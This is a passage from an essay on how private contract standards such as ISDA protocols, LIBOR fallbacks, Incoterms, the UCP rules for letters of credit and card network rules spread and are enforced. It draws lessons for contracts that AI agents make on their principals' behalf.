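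Mengle had already answered an earlier version of this objection for ISDA. Dealers hedge each swap with another, so if one counterparty fails and the dealer can't terminate, the dealer is left exposed on the other swap while prices move. In five days of November 2008, the ten-year dollar swap rate fell from 4.07% to 3.14%. On $1bn of swaps, that is a difference of $9.3m a year for ten years, worth about $77m at the time.

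Mengle also estimated the capital shortfall that abolishing netting would cause. In June 2009, banks' derivatives had a gross market value of $25.4 trillion, but their credit exposure after netting was $3.7 trillion. Applying a 30% risk weight and an 8% capital requirement to the difference gives a shortfall of about $520bn. The calculation assumes that banks would keep all the same swaps without netting, which they surely wouldn't.

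The ISDA reply is a good defence of letting a solvent party end its deals quickly. It doesn't explain why that party should also keep a payment it extracted the week before the bankruptcy. It also doesn't answer Roe's point about who bears the loss, because the $520bn estimate measures how valuable netting is to banks. The estimate also applies to a more drastic reform than Roe's, which would keep some of the privileges. The finance paper *Should Derivatives Be Privileged in Bankruptcy?* takes a position between the two. In its model, paying derivatives counterparties first moves credit risk to lenders who are worse at bearing it, which is efficient only if the gains from netting are large enough.

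Whoever is right about the size of the privilege, the two banks' consent could never have justified it, because outsiders bear the cost. A contract standard for AI agents would face the same limit if, for example, it promised buyers that their refunds would be paid before a bankrupt merchant's other debts.

### Swaps that the law refused to recognise

In the 1980s, participants in the swap market saw no risk in dealing with British councils and assumed that councils had the legal power to enter into swaps, as the House of Lords recalled in *Westdeutsche Landesbank Girozentrale v. Islington London Borough Council* (1996). Some swaps gave councils an upfront payment, which appealed to those whose taxes the government had capped.

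The London borough of Hammersmith and Fulham made nearly 600 derivatives transactions between 1987 and 1989, according to *Thirty years of ultra vires*, an article on councils and derivatives. The council had £390m of debt and hoped to pay some of the interest with profits from betting on the direction of interest rates. British rates doubled between May 1988 and October 1989. The council's auditor went to court to have the swaps declared unlawful. The council, which stood to escape its losses if the auditor won, took the auditor's side, and the banks defended the contracts.

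The banks lost in the House of Lords in *Hazell v Hammersmith and Fulham London Borough Council and Others* (1991). A council can do only what Parliament has expressly or impliedly authorised. Parliament had authorised councils to borrow, and the Court of Appeal thought some swaps might be incidental to borrowing. The Lords disagreed and held all the swaps void.

Better drafting could not have made the councils' swaps valid. Each party to an ISDA contract states that it has the power to sign, but a council without the power to make swaps also lacks the power to guarantee that it can. In *Westdeutsche*, Islington had no right to keep money paid under a void contract, so the bank recovered the part of its upfront payment that Islington had not returned, with simple interest, but not the profit it would have made on the swap.

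Parliament had already protected people who lent to councils. They did not have to ask whether a council had the power to borrow, as the environment secretary, Michael Heseltine, noted in a written answer on the day of the Hazell judgment (Hansard, 1991). No equivalent rule protected banks that made swaps with councils. Parliament gave councils a much broader general power in 2011, and Waller and Dorling, in *Interest rate swaps*, report that Plymouth City Council has since made a swap. But lawyers remain wary, and Allen & Overy's opinion for ISDA does not cover local authorities. In 2022 an English judge held that Venice had lacked the capacity for a swap on ISDA terms, but the Court of Appeal reversed the decision a year later.

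Hazell was a failure of consent in a strict legal sense, because the council's signature did not count as agreement. But the limit on the council's powers exists to protect people who signed nothing, the local residents who would have paid for the losses. AI agents will raise the same difficulty wherever the principal's own power to contract is limited, as with a public body or a 15-year-old. An agent can tick a box confirming that its principal has the power to buy, but if the principal lacks that power, the confirmation will have no more legal effect than the council's signature did.

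American dealers had a different worry, that their swaps might be illegal futures. A futures contract sets the price of something now for a later date, and US law had long required futures to trade on a regulated exchange. In 1974 Congress widened the law to cover futures on almost anything, including interest rates. A swap closely resembles a series of futures. If a court ruled that swaps were futures, the party losing money on one could refuse to pay, arguing that the contract had been illegal from the start.

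The threat became more concrete in 1990, when a federal judge in New York held that certain private contracts for North Sea oil, which the traders had thought of as ordinary sales for later delivery, were futures. In 1993 the futures regulator exempted most swaps, but only if they were not part of an interchangeable class with standardised economic terms. That condition didn't affect ISDA's legal boilerplate, but it meant that the more alike the trades became, the weaker their legal protection was. In 1998 the regulator asked publicly whether it should revise the exemption, which unsettled dealers again.

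Congress ended the doubt with the Commodity Futures Modernization Act of December 2000. The Act excluded most privately negotiated swaps from the futures law if both sides were "eligible contract participants", such as companies with more than $10m in assets. Failing to meet the conditions of the exclusion would not by itself make a deal between such parties unenforceable. The Act also overrode state gambling laws that the losing side might have used to avoid paying.

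The parties had agreed and had the power to agree, but Congress had imposed a ban to protect the wider public, and only Congress could lift it. Lifting it gave dealers certainty but also left swaps, including the kind AIG sold, almost free of federal oversight. The official US inquiry into the financial crisis later called the Act a turning point on the way to the crisis. In 2010 Congress brought swaps back under regulation but kept the rule that made them enforceable, a combination it could have adopted in 2000. When an industry asks for a statute to make its standard contract enforceable, legislators can reasonably ask for supervision in return.

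### Signing away an advantage

When a large bank fails, regulators want a day or two to move its swaps to a healthy bank before its counterparties terminate them. After 2008, several countries passed laws that suspend termination rights for that long, but these laws have limited reach across borders. A fund with an English-law contract might ask an English court to ignore an American suspension, and nobody was sure how the court would rule.

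So regulators turned to ISDA. Signatories to its 2014 Resolution Stay Protocol agreed to amend their contracts to respect other countries' suspensions as though the contracts were under those countries' law. Governments needed the contract because it could bind firms across borders where a statute could not. The protocol also restricted firms from terminating contracts with one company in a banking group because an affiliate had gone into US bankruptcy.

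ISDA (2014) announced that 18 major banks had signed the protocol at its launch. Mayer Brown's *The ISDA Resolution Stay Protocol* (2014) reports that those banks had promised their regulators they would sign, and counts more than 100 signatory institutions on the first day. Investment firms stayed out, so the rest were probably mostly the banks' own subsidiaries. The regulators said that contractual or statutory suspensions now covered more than 90% of the 18 banks' privately negotiated trading.

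The investment firms argued that the right to leave a failing bank at once was valuable, and that they had a duty to their clients not to give it up voluntarily. ISDA agreed with them in its *Resolution Protocol*.

Even a few refusals could undermine the protocol. Beaumont (2014) points out in *Banks Agree to ISDA Resolution Stay Protocol Despite Buy-Side Resistance* that a single counterparty outside the protocol would be free to terminate its contracts while the others had to wait up to 48 hours. Each firm therefore does better if everyone else signs and it doesn't. The banks didn't want to be the only ones bound, so they insisted on a way out if regulators failed to bring in the rest of the market. ISDA itself said that legislation would be the most effective solution.

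ISDA's 2018 version of the protocol became binding in practice because of rules US regulators issued in 2017. According to Polsinelli, the rules prohibited large financial institutions from continuing to trade under contracts without the new terms. The rules did not directly oblige clients such as hedge funds or manufacturers to sign anything, but a client had to sign the protocol or stop trading with those institutions. Most of the institutions were expected to ask for signatures on any deal from the start of 2019.

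According to Beaumont, some critics objected in 2014 that regulators were using a private association to avoid the democratic process. The American rules partly addressed this objection because regulators had to publish drafts and take comments, but a foreign fund whose only connection to the United States was its bank had less say.

Relying on consent failed in 2014 because firms had sensible reasons to withhold it. Regulators overrode their choice because a disorderly bank failure harms many people besides the bank's counterparties. Drafters of standards for AI agents should expect the same resistance to any term that burdens the signer and mainly benefits others, such as a duty to halt an agent that is harming third parties. Companies that sell agents may well support such a duty in principle but wait for their competitors to adopt it first.

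### Replacing LIBOR

The London Interbank Offered Rate, or LIBOR, was a daily estimate of what large banks would pay to borrow from each other. Congress later estimated that more than $200 trillion worth of contracts used it. Most of them incorporated the published rate by reference, by naming it. But banks had manipulated LIBOR, and few real loans remained to base it on. In 2017 the British regulator said that it would not compel banks to keep contributing estimates after 2021.

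Many contracts would then refer to a rate that nobody published. ISDA's older definitions told the parties to ask leading banks for quotes, which might work for a brief interruption but not for the remaining 20 years of a swap. ISDA published new definitions for future trades and, in October 2020, a protocol for existing ones. The new terms replaced LIBOR with an overnight rate based on actual transactions, plus a fixed margin equal to the median gap between the two rates over the previous five years. For three-month dollar LIBOR, the margin was about 0.26 percentage points.

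Before the launch, 257 firms had signed. More than 12,000 had signed by the time the protocol took effect in January 2021, and about 15,000 by the end of that year. Clearing houses, which stand between the two sides of many swaps, put the same terms into their rulebooks and so changed all of their contracts at once. Regulators were pressing firms to sign this protocol too, so the much higher take-up than in 2014 probably has more to do with the terms. A median gap does not obviously favour either side, and a firm that refused to sign would itself be left with a broken contract.

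Bonds and loans had no such mechanism. A company that has issued a floating-rate bond may not know who holds it, and many US bonds require every holder's consent to a change in the interest rate. The Trust Indenture Act of 1939 also protects each holder's right to payment, which made lawyers nervous about any change by majority vote. Some holders would have had good reason to refuse. Under many old bonds, the rate would freeze at the last published LIBOR, which in June 2023 was about 5.5% for three-month dollars. A holder could hope to collect interest at that rate for years, even if market rates fell.

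Congress dealt with these contracts in the Adjustable Interest Rate (LIBOR) Act of March 2022. If a contract under US law had no workable replacement for LIBOR, the Act inserted one after June 30, 2023: the new dollar overnight rate plus the same margins ISDA had used. Contracts with a clear replacement kept it. The Act also protected people who applied the new rate from lawsuits and amended the Trust Indenture Act to remove the objection about bondholders' rights. Britain instead had its regulator order the continued publication of an artificial LIBOR for some currencies, so that old contracts could keep referring to LIBOR for a while.

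LIBOR came closest to being purely a failure of consent. Contracts were breaking because nobody could collect enough signatures to amend them, and the remedy did little harm to people outside those contracts. When the government stepped in, ISDA's formula had been public for more than a year, and thousands of firms had signed the protocol that adopted it. The Federal Reserve, which wrote the detailed rules, chose the protocol's replacement rate for derivatives whose parties had never signed the protocol.

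## Incoterms and the rules for letters of credit

Exporters adopt two sets of private rules by naming them, just as contracts adopted LIBOR. The International Chamber of Commerce (ICC), a business association in Paris, publishes both. Its Incoterms define delivery terms such as FOB and CIF. Its Uniform Customs and Practice for Documentary Credits (UCP) governs letters of credit, in which a bank promises to pay an exporter who hands over the right documents. Neither set had an incentive comparable to the capital relief for netting, so both are better tests of how far a private text can spread without a push from regulators.

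### One lost shipment under two terms

Suppose an American manufacturer sells tractors to an importer in Buenos Aires and loads them onto a ship at Houston. If the ship sinks in the Atlantic and neither firm is at fault, the delivery term in their contract decides who bears the loss.

Suppose they agreed on "FOB Houston, Incoterms 2020" at $100,000. FOB ("free on board") required the seller to clear the tractors for export and put them on a ship that the buyer had booked. The risk passed to the buyer once the tractors were on board, so the buyer still owes $100,000 even though they sank. It can recover the money from an insurer only if it bought a policy, and FOB does not require either side to buy one.

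Under "CIF Buenos Aires, Incoterms 2020" (cost, insurance and freight), the seller also books the ship, pays the freight and insures the cargo for the buyer, so the price is higher, say $108,000. The risk still passes to the buyer on loading at Houston, as it does under FOB, even though the seller pays for carriage to Buenos Aires. But the buyer now has an insurance policy, which must cover at least 110% of the price.

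| | FOB Houston | CIF Buenos Aires |
|---|---|---|
| Who books and pays for the ship | buyer | seller |
| Who must insure the voyage | nobody | seller |
| When the risk passes to the buyer | on loading at Houston | on loading at Houston |
| What the buyer owes after the sinking | $100,000 | $108,000 |
| What the buyer can claim from insurers | whatever it insured itself | at least $118,800 |

Under CIF, the seller only has to buy the most basic standard insurance, which pays out if the ship sinks but not if a wave washes a crate off the deck. An importer who wants the seller to bear the risk of the voyage needs a different term, such as DAP (delivered at place).

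Part of the confusion comes from the place named after each term. According to the ICC's *Incoterms® 2010*, the place named after FOB is where delivery happens and the risk passes, while the place named after CIF is only where the prepaid carriage ends. The ICC's *Commercial law and practice* page acknowledges that many users may not fully understand the practical consequences of choosing one term over another.

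### Revisions and omissions

The ICC was founded in 1919 and soon asked merchants in 13 countries what they meant by six common trade terms. The findings, published in 1923, showed that the merchants disagreed. According to the ICC's *Incoterms® Rules history*, a larger survey in 1928 covered more than 30 countries, and the first Incoterms followed in 1936.

Most later editions followed changes in transport. The ICC added rail terms in 1953 and an airport version of FOB in 1974. Containers caused more difficulty because an exporter usually leaves a container at a terminal some time before loading, but under FOB bears the risk until it is on the ship. In 1980 the ICC created a term for goods handed over on shore, which became FCA (free carrier). It rewrote the whole set in 1990 and cut thirteen terms to eleven in 2010. Among other things, the current edition, from 2020, lets parties using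 FCA agree that the carrier will give the seller a document showing that the goods are on board, because banks often require one before they pay under a letter of credit.

A new edition doesn't change existing contracts, so a sale that names Incoterms 2010 keeps the 2010 terms. This causes little trouble because most sales are over within months. The ICC has never needed anything like ISDA's amendment protocols, which exist because a swap can last 30 years.

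The terms cover tasks, costs and risks. They do not settle when the buyer must pay, what it can claim for defective tractors, or which country's law applies. They also leave out title, meaning ownership, probably because ownership matters to outsiders, such as creditors or a bank with a claim on the seller's stock, and two traders cannot settle their rights for them.

### The American meaning of FOB

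Article 2 of the American Uniform Commercial Code, which covers sales of goods, has its own definition of FOB in section 2-319. Sellers can use the term with any kind of transport. Under "FOB place of shipment", the risk passes to the buyer when the seller puts the goods in the carrier's hands. Under "FOB place of destination", the seller bears the cost and risk of getting the goods there.

If the tractor contract had said "FOB Buenos Aires" and a court applied the Code, the seller would bear the loss of tractors that were lost with the ship. Under the Incoterms, "FOB Buenos Aires" makes no sense for goods leaving Houston, because FOB must name the port of loading. Even "FOB Houston" has different meanings in the two systems. If the tractors burn on the quay after the carrier has taken them, the buyer bears the loss under the Code, but the seller bears it under the Incoterms.

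The Code's definition applies "unless otherwise agreed", so the parties can avoid it by writing "Incoterms 2020" after the port. If they leave those words out, the meaning of the same form may depend on where the buyer is. Two American firms would get the Code's meaning. If an American firm sold to a buyer in Argentina, the UN Convention on Contracts for the International Sale of Goods would normally displace the Code, and a court would probably turn to the Incoterms. The United Kingdom has not joined the convention, so with a British buyer the meaning depends on whether American or English law governs the contract.

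The Code's sponsors tried to fix this in 2003 by approving amendments that would have deleted its definitions of FOB and CIF as out of step with commercial practice. The states did not adopt the amendments, and the sponsors withdrew them in 2011. The statute therefore kept an older American usage that its own drafters no longer wanted. Legislators who define terms for AI agents' contracts early could also leave outdated definitions in the law, so they would be wise to let the parties choose others.

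### Gasoline for Ecuador

PetroEcuador, Ecuador's state oil company, once invited bids to supply 140,000 barrels of gasoline "CFR", which is CIF without the insurance. BP won the contract and loaded the gasoline in Texas. The contract limited the gasoline's gum content, and an inspection firm appointed by PetroEcuador found the cargo within the limit before it sailed. The gasoline was over the limit when it reached Ecuador. PetroEcuador refused to accept it, and BP resold it at a loss of about $2m.

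The contract in *BP Oil International, Ltd. v. Empresa Estatal Petroleos de Ecuador* (Fifth Circuit, 2003) used the letters CFR, apparently without naming the Incoterms, and specified the law of Ecuador. The trial judge applied Ecuador's domestic law, which he understood to require sound goods on arrival, and ruled against BP. The Fifth Circuit reversed. Ecuador had ratified the UN sales convention, so choosing Ecuadorian law meant choosing the convention unless the parties expressly excluded it. Under Article 9(2) of the convention, a contract includes any usage that the parties knew or ought to have known, if people in that trade widely know it and regularly observe it. The judges held that the Incoterms qualified, so the risk had passed in Texas, when the gasoline crossed the ship's rail.

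PetroEcuador alleged that BP had bought the gasoline "as is" and skimped on the additive that prevents gum. A seller who knows of a hidden defect remains liable under the convention, so the judges sent the case back for evidence on that point alone.

They also wrote that CFR passes title as well as risk, but the Incoterms do not deal with title. In *Milos Product Tanker Corp. v. Valero* (2024), the Ninth Circuit cited *BP Oil* when it described a jet fuel sale in the same way. The ICC cannot correct a court precedent by revising the Incoterms.

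### Evidence of a custom

The Fifth Circuit cited no evidence of what oil traders do. It based its finding of usage on a trial court's decision from the previous year and a law school textbook, which reported that French and German courts had treated the Incoterms as custom. A Texas trial court later used the same article of the convention to give CIF its ICC meaning in a dispute over Chinese explosives, according to Unilex's case summary, *China North Chemical Industries Corporation v. Beston Chemical Corporation* (2006).

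In *Custom in the Courts* (2015), the law professor Lisa Bernstein examined reported American cases under the Uniform Commercial Code and found that courts rarely had good evidence of trade usage. Litigants seldom produced statistics on what traders did or testimony from independent experts. More often they relied on the word of a party or its employees, who had a stake in the outcome.

Bernstein had earlier questioned whether many such customs exist at all. In *The Questionable Empirical Basis of Article 2's Incorporation Strategy* (1999), she studied American trade associations that tried to write down the customs of trades such as hay, grain and silk in the late nineteenth and early twentieth centuries. Merchants who dealt with one another regularly often disagreed about what the custom was. The ICC's 1923 survey also found disagreement about six of the best-known trade terms, so the ICC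 had to choose among several usages when it published the Incoterms, rather than simply record one.

Her study of court cases probably overrepresents murky disputes, because parties with a clear custom between them are likely to settle before a judgment is published. The finding also matters less for the Incoterms than for an unwritten practice like the one CFH tried to prove against Merrill Lynch, because a judge who accepts the Incoterms as usage can at least look up what they mean.

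It is harder to show that a particular trader "knew or ought to have known" the Incoterms, given what the ICC concedes about how well its users understand them. Sandvik (2026), in *Incoterms and Jurisdiction in Sales*, reports another objection, that the case for treating the terms as usage weakened when the ICC registered "Incoterms" as a trademark around 2010. This seems a minor problem, since owning a name does not stop people from following a practice. The dated editions are a bigger problem, because a new edition cannot already be a custom on the day it takes effect, so a court that relies on usage may have to apply an older one.

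AI agents could supply some of the evidence that Bernstein found missing, since they can log every term they accept. A trade body could then show a court how many sales had used its clause. But if thousands of agents accepted the clause because it was the default setting, the log would not show that their principals knew about it. Drafters of a new standard should therefore get people to name it in their contracts and not rely on a court to recognize it as a trade usage.

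### A delivery term that chooses the court

A firm in the EU can sue over a sale in the defendant's home country or in the place where "under the contract" the seller delivered the goods or should have. The French company Electrosteel did not pay its Italian supplier, Edil Centro, which sued in Italy. The contract said "Franco nostra sede", roughly "free at our premises". The supplier argued that this meant the same as the Incoterm EXW (ex works), under which the buyer collects the goods from the seller.

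In *Electrosteel Europe SA v Edil Centro SpA* (2011), the Court of Justice of the European Union told national courts to consider every contract term that could clearly identify the place of delivery, including terms that trade usage recognises, such as the Incoterms. If the contract leaves the place unclear, delivery happens where the buyer physically receives the goods. The Court left the Italian court to decide what the clause "Franco nostra sede" meant.

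Sandvik, a Finnish law professor, thinks the ruling stretches the Incoterms beyond their purpose. The ICC wrote them to allocate duties, costs and risk, not to select a court. Most of them place delivery in the seller's country, so a buyer who agrees to FCA to get a good price may have unknowingly agreed to a lawsuit abroad. German judges have held that it doesn't matter whether the parties knew of this effect.

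Italy's highest court has been reluctant to follow *Electrosteel* that far. In 2019 it held that an FCA term did not give Italian courts jurisdiction over a French buyer. The judges ask whether the parties clearly meant the term to identify the place of delivery as well as to divide risks and costs, according to EAPIL's *Italian Supreme Court Rules on the Relevance of the Incoterm FCA* (2020), a post on a European law association's blog. In 2022 the court gave no effect to an EXW term in a sale of wine to Poland, apparently because it appeared among the conditions for setting the price. Under the American definition, by contrast, FOB is a delivery term even if the parties mention it only next to the price.

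Sandvik would presume that a delivery term alone does not choose a court. That is the better rule, because traders reading the ICC's text would find no warning that it might. Until the EU judges adopt it, the safest course is to include an express clause naming the court, as Sandvik recommends. An AI agent that picks delivery terms by comparing prices would need an instruction to include one.

### Payment against documents

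A delivery term does not assure the exporter of payment. The tractor maker does not want to ship to a stranger on credit, and the importer does not want to pay before anything is on a ship. A letter of credit puts banks between them. Levit (2008), in *Bottom-Up Law-Making Through a Pluralist Lens*, follows a sale of this kind, with John Deere as the exporter. Under the current rules, the UCP 600, in force since July 2007, the sale of the tractors on CIF terms would go like this:

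1. The importer asks its bank in Buenos Aires, the issuing bank, to open a credit for $108,000. It lists the documents that the exporter must produce, such as an invoice, an insurance policy, an inspection certificate and a bill of lading dated no later than June 30. The bill of lading is the carrier's receipt, and its holder can collect the goods.
2. The issuing bank sends the credit to a bank in New York, which passes it on to the exporter. For a fee, the New York bank may "confirm" the credit by adding its own promise to pay.
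3. The exporter checks that it can produce every document on time. If it can't, it should ask for a change before shipping. Once the bank has issued the credit, nobody can cancel or amend it without the exporter's agreement.
4. The exporter loads the tractors, collects the documents and presents them to the New York bank, which forwards them to Buenos Aires.
5. Each bank that examines the documents has up to five banking days to do so. A bank that refuses them must send one notice listing every discrepancy. If it misses the deadline or sends a defective notice, it loses the right to refuse.
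6. If the documents comply, the issuing bank must pay. It gives them to the importer, who normally pays the bank and uses the bill of lading to collect the tractors.

Under article 4, the credit is separate from the sale, and under article 5, banks deal with documents, not goods. So if the ship sinks after the carrier issues the bill of lading, the exporter still presents its documents and receives $108,000. The importer gets the insurance policy with the other documents. The Incoterm and the credit are compatible because the buyer bears the risk of the voyage under both.

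A bank clerk in Buenos Aires can check whether an inspector signed a certificate but not whether a tractor works, so the importer's protection depends on which documents it asks for. Exporters' paperwork often contains errors. Levit cites Ronald Mann, an American law professor, who argues that a letter of credit is therefore better understood as a way to have banks verify a deal than as a guarantee of payment.

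### Why the banks wanted the same rules

If the New York bank pays the exporter and the Buenos Aires bank then judges the documents by other rules, the New York bank may not get its money back. Common rules are therefore useful to a bank only if banks abroad use them too. This is a network benefit, a gain from using a term because many others use it. Like swap dealers, many large banks also act in both roles, issuing credits for their own importers and paying exporters on credits that other banks have issued. They therefore have little reason to want rules that heavily favour either role.

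According to Levit's *A Bottom-Up Approach to International Lawmaking*, American banks lobbied the ICC for common rules in the mid-1920s, partly because they wanted banks abroad to accept their letters. The ICC published the first version of these rules, the UCP, in 1933, but they became widespread only after a revision in 1951. Banks now almost always make international credits subject to the UCP, and most refuse to issue them on any other basis. The standard electronic message that banks use to send each other credits has a field for the applicable rules. An exporter could insist on other rules but would have trouble finding a bank to agree, so the UCP is binding in practice.

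Bankers dominate the ICC commission that writes the rules for letters of credit. Its members vote by country, and a country has one, two or three votes depending on the dues it pays. When Levit described the system in 2005, France, Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States had three each. The group that drafted the 1993 edition included bankers and law professors but no exporters, importers, carriers or insurers. The text protects the banks, so a bank that pays against a forged document that looked genuine is not liable to the importer.

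But the drafters' interests did not always prevail. Under the 1993 edition, a bank had a "reasonable time" of up to seven banking days to examine documents. Many banks took this as permission to hold the money until the seventh day. The commission and its expert panels said that a reasonable time was sometimes much shorter, which led to arguments about what was reasonable in each case. The 2007 edition replaced the "reasonable time" standard with a maximum of five banking days.

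The ICC also interprets the rules. By 2008 its banking commission had issued more than 600 opinions on questions from bankers, traders and freight companies. Since 1997 the ICC has offered DOCDEX, a service in which specialists decide disputes on written evidence. A decision cost $5,000 for credits under $500,000 and usually took two or three months. The commission's technical adviser had to approve every decision, so the ICC controlled how its own rules were interpreted in these cases. Decisions bind the parties only if they agree to be bound. Otherwise the loser can still go to court.

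### From bankers' practice to statute

Levit calls this process "bottom-up lawmaking". A small group of practitioners with similar interests writes down rules based on its own practice, then interprets and updates them. Eventually courts and legislatures take them up. She notes that the commission first warned readers not to treat its opinions as legally binding, later called them authoritative, and by the late 1990s was pointing out that litigants had used one successfully in court.

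In the United States, Article 5 of the Uniform Commercial Code covers letters of credit. Its 1995 revision drew heavily on the UCP and provides that if a credit incorporates the UCP, the UCP prevails over Article 5 where they conflict, except on a short list of provisions that the parties cannot change. Even if a credit does not incorporate the UCP, section 5-108 requires banks to follow the standard practice of institutions that regularly issue letters of credit. The judge decides what that practice is, as a matter of interpretation, after hearing evidence from the parties.

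Levit's example is *Voest-Alpine Trading USA Corp. v. Bank of China* (2000). An American company sold a chemical to a Chinese buyer, and the Bank of China refused the documents. The letter of credit had the words of the seller's name in the wrong order, the certificate of origin misspelled the port, and a faxed copy had the wrong credit number. In its telex, the bank said it was contacting the buyer about the discrepancies and holding the documents at the seller's disposal. The Texas judge held that this was not a clear refusal, so under the UCP the bank had lost its right to object. The judge also used an opinion of the ICC's banking commission to decide that the errors were too trivial to justify refusing payment. An appeal court upheld the decision.

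This judge had much better evidence of practice than the courts Bernstein studied, because the trade had written its practice down and the contract named the text. The Code also required her to look for it.

Levit's history complicates the argument between Dalhuisen and Klementiev over whether a private body can make law. Dalhuisen would be right that bankers wrote most of the rules. But the Texas judge applied the UCP because the parties had chosen it and a state statute required her to respect bankers' practice. Levit describes the UCP as only the "law of the contract". Legislators could override it at any time, so, she reports, the bankers sought the approval of official lawmakers. Klementiev's test of what a judge applies and why still explains the result better than Dalhuisen's view.

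Levit also sees a drawback to this success. She argues that as the commission became more concerned with defending its territory, it paid less attention to new practices, including credits issued by non-bank companies and credits handled online. A private body can fall behind trade practice, as the American states did with FOB, though the ICC has revised its rules about once a decade.

### Fraud stays with the courts

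The UCP has no rule for an exporter who fills the crates with rubbish but presents documents that are in order. Its basic principle would require the bank to pay. Article 5 of the Uniform Commercial Code has a rule on fraud, and it doesn't have to give way because the UCP has no conflicting rule.

The American rule began with *Sztejn v. J. Henry Schroder Banking Corp.* (1941). A buyer of hog bristles alleged that its supplier in India had shipped crates of cow hair and other worthless material, then drawn on the letter of credit with documents that described bristles. A New York judge assumed for the purpose of the hearing that this was true and refused to dismiss the buyer's suit to stop payment. He reasoned that the separation of the letter of credit from the sale should not protect a dishonest seller.

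Under Section 5-109 of the Code, a bank acting in good faith may pay or refuse if a required document is forged or materially fraudulent, or if payment would help the exporter commit a material fraud. The importer can also ask a court to stop the payment. The importer must show that it is more likely than not to prove the fraud, and the court must ensure that the exporter and others are protected against loss if the accusation is wrong. But the issuing bank must still reimburse certain innocent parties, such as a confirming bank that has already paid in good faith.

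A committee of bankers could hardly have written this part as a rule for checking documents, because a clerk with five days and a folder of papers can't question witnesses or decide who is lying. Only a court can order a bank not to pay. The bankers also didn't want to investigate their customers' suppliers, and a standard that let banks refuse payment on suspicion would have made letters of credit much less useful to honest exporters.

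Leaving fraud to national courts means that outcomes vary by country. In *United City Merchants v Royal Bank of Canada* (1982), an employee of the loading brokers had put a false date on a bill of lading to hide that the goods were shipped a day late. The House of Lords held that the bank had to pay because the seller had not known the date was false. The American section covers a forged or materially fraudulent document regardless of who falsified it, although a one-day error might not count as material.

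The ICC has nevertheless changed who bears the loss from a fraud. Some credits promise payment months after the exporter presents its documents, and exporters often sell that promise to a bank at a discount to get cash at once. The Spanish bank Santander paid early on such a credit, and the fraud came to light before the payment was due. In 2000 the English Court of Appeal held that the issuing bank did not have to reimburse Santander, because it had not authorised Santander to pay in advance. Article 12 of the UCP 600 gives that authority to a bank that the issuer nominates to accept or pay later, so that bank can recover its money and the loss will usually fall on the importer. Banks put each new credit under the latest edition, so the bankers' commission reversed the ruling for nearly every later credit in the world by changing its own text.

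## Credit card network rules and purchases made by agents

Card networks can also shift losses by rewriting their own rules, as the bankers' commission did for letters of credit. Their rules apply to many more businesses than the commission's, including small cafés, and the networks enforce them with fines. The rules cover purchases that an AI agent makes by card, although the networks wrote them mostly with shoppers who place their own orders in mind.

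### How the rules reach a shop

Suppose a shopper buys shoes with a Visa card. The shop has a contract with its own bank, called the acquirer, which collects card payments for it. The shop usually has no contract with Visa or with the issuer, the bank that gave the shopper the card. The issuer and the acquirer each have a contract with Visa. Visa's rulebook (Visa, 2024) has sections on merchant agreements and on liabilities between members.

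If a shop breaks a rule, Visa charges the acquirer, which recovers the money from the shop under a clause in the merchant agreement. Visa can therefore use ordinary contracts to discipline a shop it has never dealt with.

Chargebacks follow the same chain. If the shoes never arrive, the shopper complains to the issuer, which takes the $120 back from the acquirer, which takes it from the shop. The shop can reply with evidence, such as a delivery record. If the two banks still disagree, the network decides and charges the loser a fee. No court is involved, and the shop goes without the money during the dispute. A small-business owner in a 2023 Visa press release described losing a membership fee in a dispute and then paying a penalty.

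A merchant that ignores the rules can lose its acquirer. Mastercard keeps a list of merchants that acquirers have dropped, and entries normally stay on it for five years. Other acquirers check the list before accepting a merchant, so a listed merchant may be unable to find a new one. This makes the card rules binding in practice for any merchant whose customers expect to pay by card.

### A data security standard and a disputed $13m

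The networks used this chain to spread the Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard (PCI). It sets rules for how businesses protect card data, for example by encrypting card numbers sent over public networks. Five card companies agreed on the standard in 2004 and in 2006 set up a council to maintain it. The council writes the standard, and the networks enforce it through the acquirers.

Genesco, a Nashville shoe and hat retailer, learned in 2010 that hackers had put software on its network to capture card details on their way to its banks. Visa decided that Genesco had broken the standard and fined each of Genesco's two acquirers, Wells Fargo and Fifth Third, $5,000. It also charged them nearly $13.3m, calculated using a formula in its rules, to compensate issuers for fraud and other costs. The banks collected the money from Genesco.

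Genesco sued Visa in 2013, relying partly on rights it had taken over from the banks. It denied breaking the standard and argued that Visa had not shown that the hackers stole the accounts in question. It also argued that the charges were an unlawful penalty. A federal judge let the case go ahead, but the parties settled before any court ruled on the penalty question. In its financial statements for 2016, Genesco reported a gain of about $9m from settling litigation over the intrusion.

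The size of that settlement suggests Visa's position was weaker than it appeared from its rulebook. ISDA's market quotation method also set damages without a judge, but it used figures from outside dealers, whereas Visa itself wrote the formula, decided that a breach had occurred and calculated the damages.

Most merchants have weaker grounds than Genesco for contesting a network's charges, because a merchant's agreement with its acquirer may oblige it to pay whether or not the network was right to impose them. In 2023 the Fifth Circuit held that the restaurant group Landry's had to reimburse its payment processor for about $20m of Visa and Mastercard charges after a data breach. It also upheld the dismissal of Landry's claims against the networks.

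### What the statutes add

Contract law alone would not stop a card issuer from making the cardholder pay for everything a thief buys. In 1970, Congress capped a credit cardholder's liability for unauthorized use at $50, and only Congress, not the card contract, can raise that cap. The networks later promised cardholders zero liability for most unauthorized transactions, but a network can narrow its promise by changing its rules.

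Some states also turned parts of the security standard into law. Since 2010, Nevada has required businesses that accept cards to comply with the current version of PCI, so the card companies' council can change those businesses' legal obligations by revising the standard. A business that complies is generally not liable for damages from a breach unless it was grossly negligent or acted deliberately. Washington lets issuers recover the cost of replacing cards from large businesses that were careless with card data, but exempts a business that had recently passed a PCI assessment.

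Minnesota's 2007 law copies one of PCI's central rules without naming the standard. It bans businesses from keeping sensitive card data after the bank has approved a payment. An issuer can sue a business that breaks the ban even though the two have no contract. Issuers sued Target under the law after the retailer's 2013 breach, and a judge allowed the claim to proceed.

These statutes did little to spread the standard, because the networks had already made it hard to refuse. They gave remedies to people outside the chain, or rights that the firms in the chain could not take away. The most important for AI agents is the $50 cap on cardholder liability, which applies only if the use was *unauthorized*. A thief's purchase clearly qualifies, but it is much less clear whether an agent's purchase does when the cardholder chose the agent and gave it the card.

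### Buying concert tickets through AP2

In an example from Currency Research's *Pioneering Agentic Payments Technology to Power Commerce in the Age of AI* (2025), a user asks an agent for the best size 12 running shoes, and it buys 12 pairs. The merchant ships what the agent ordered and the card details are genuine, so somebody has to show what the user asked for.

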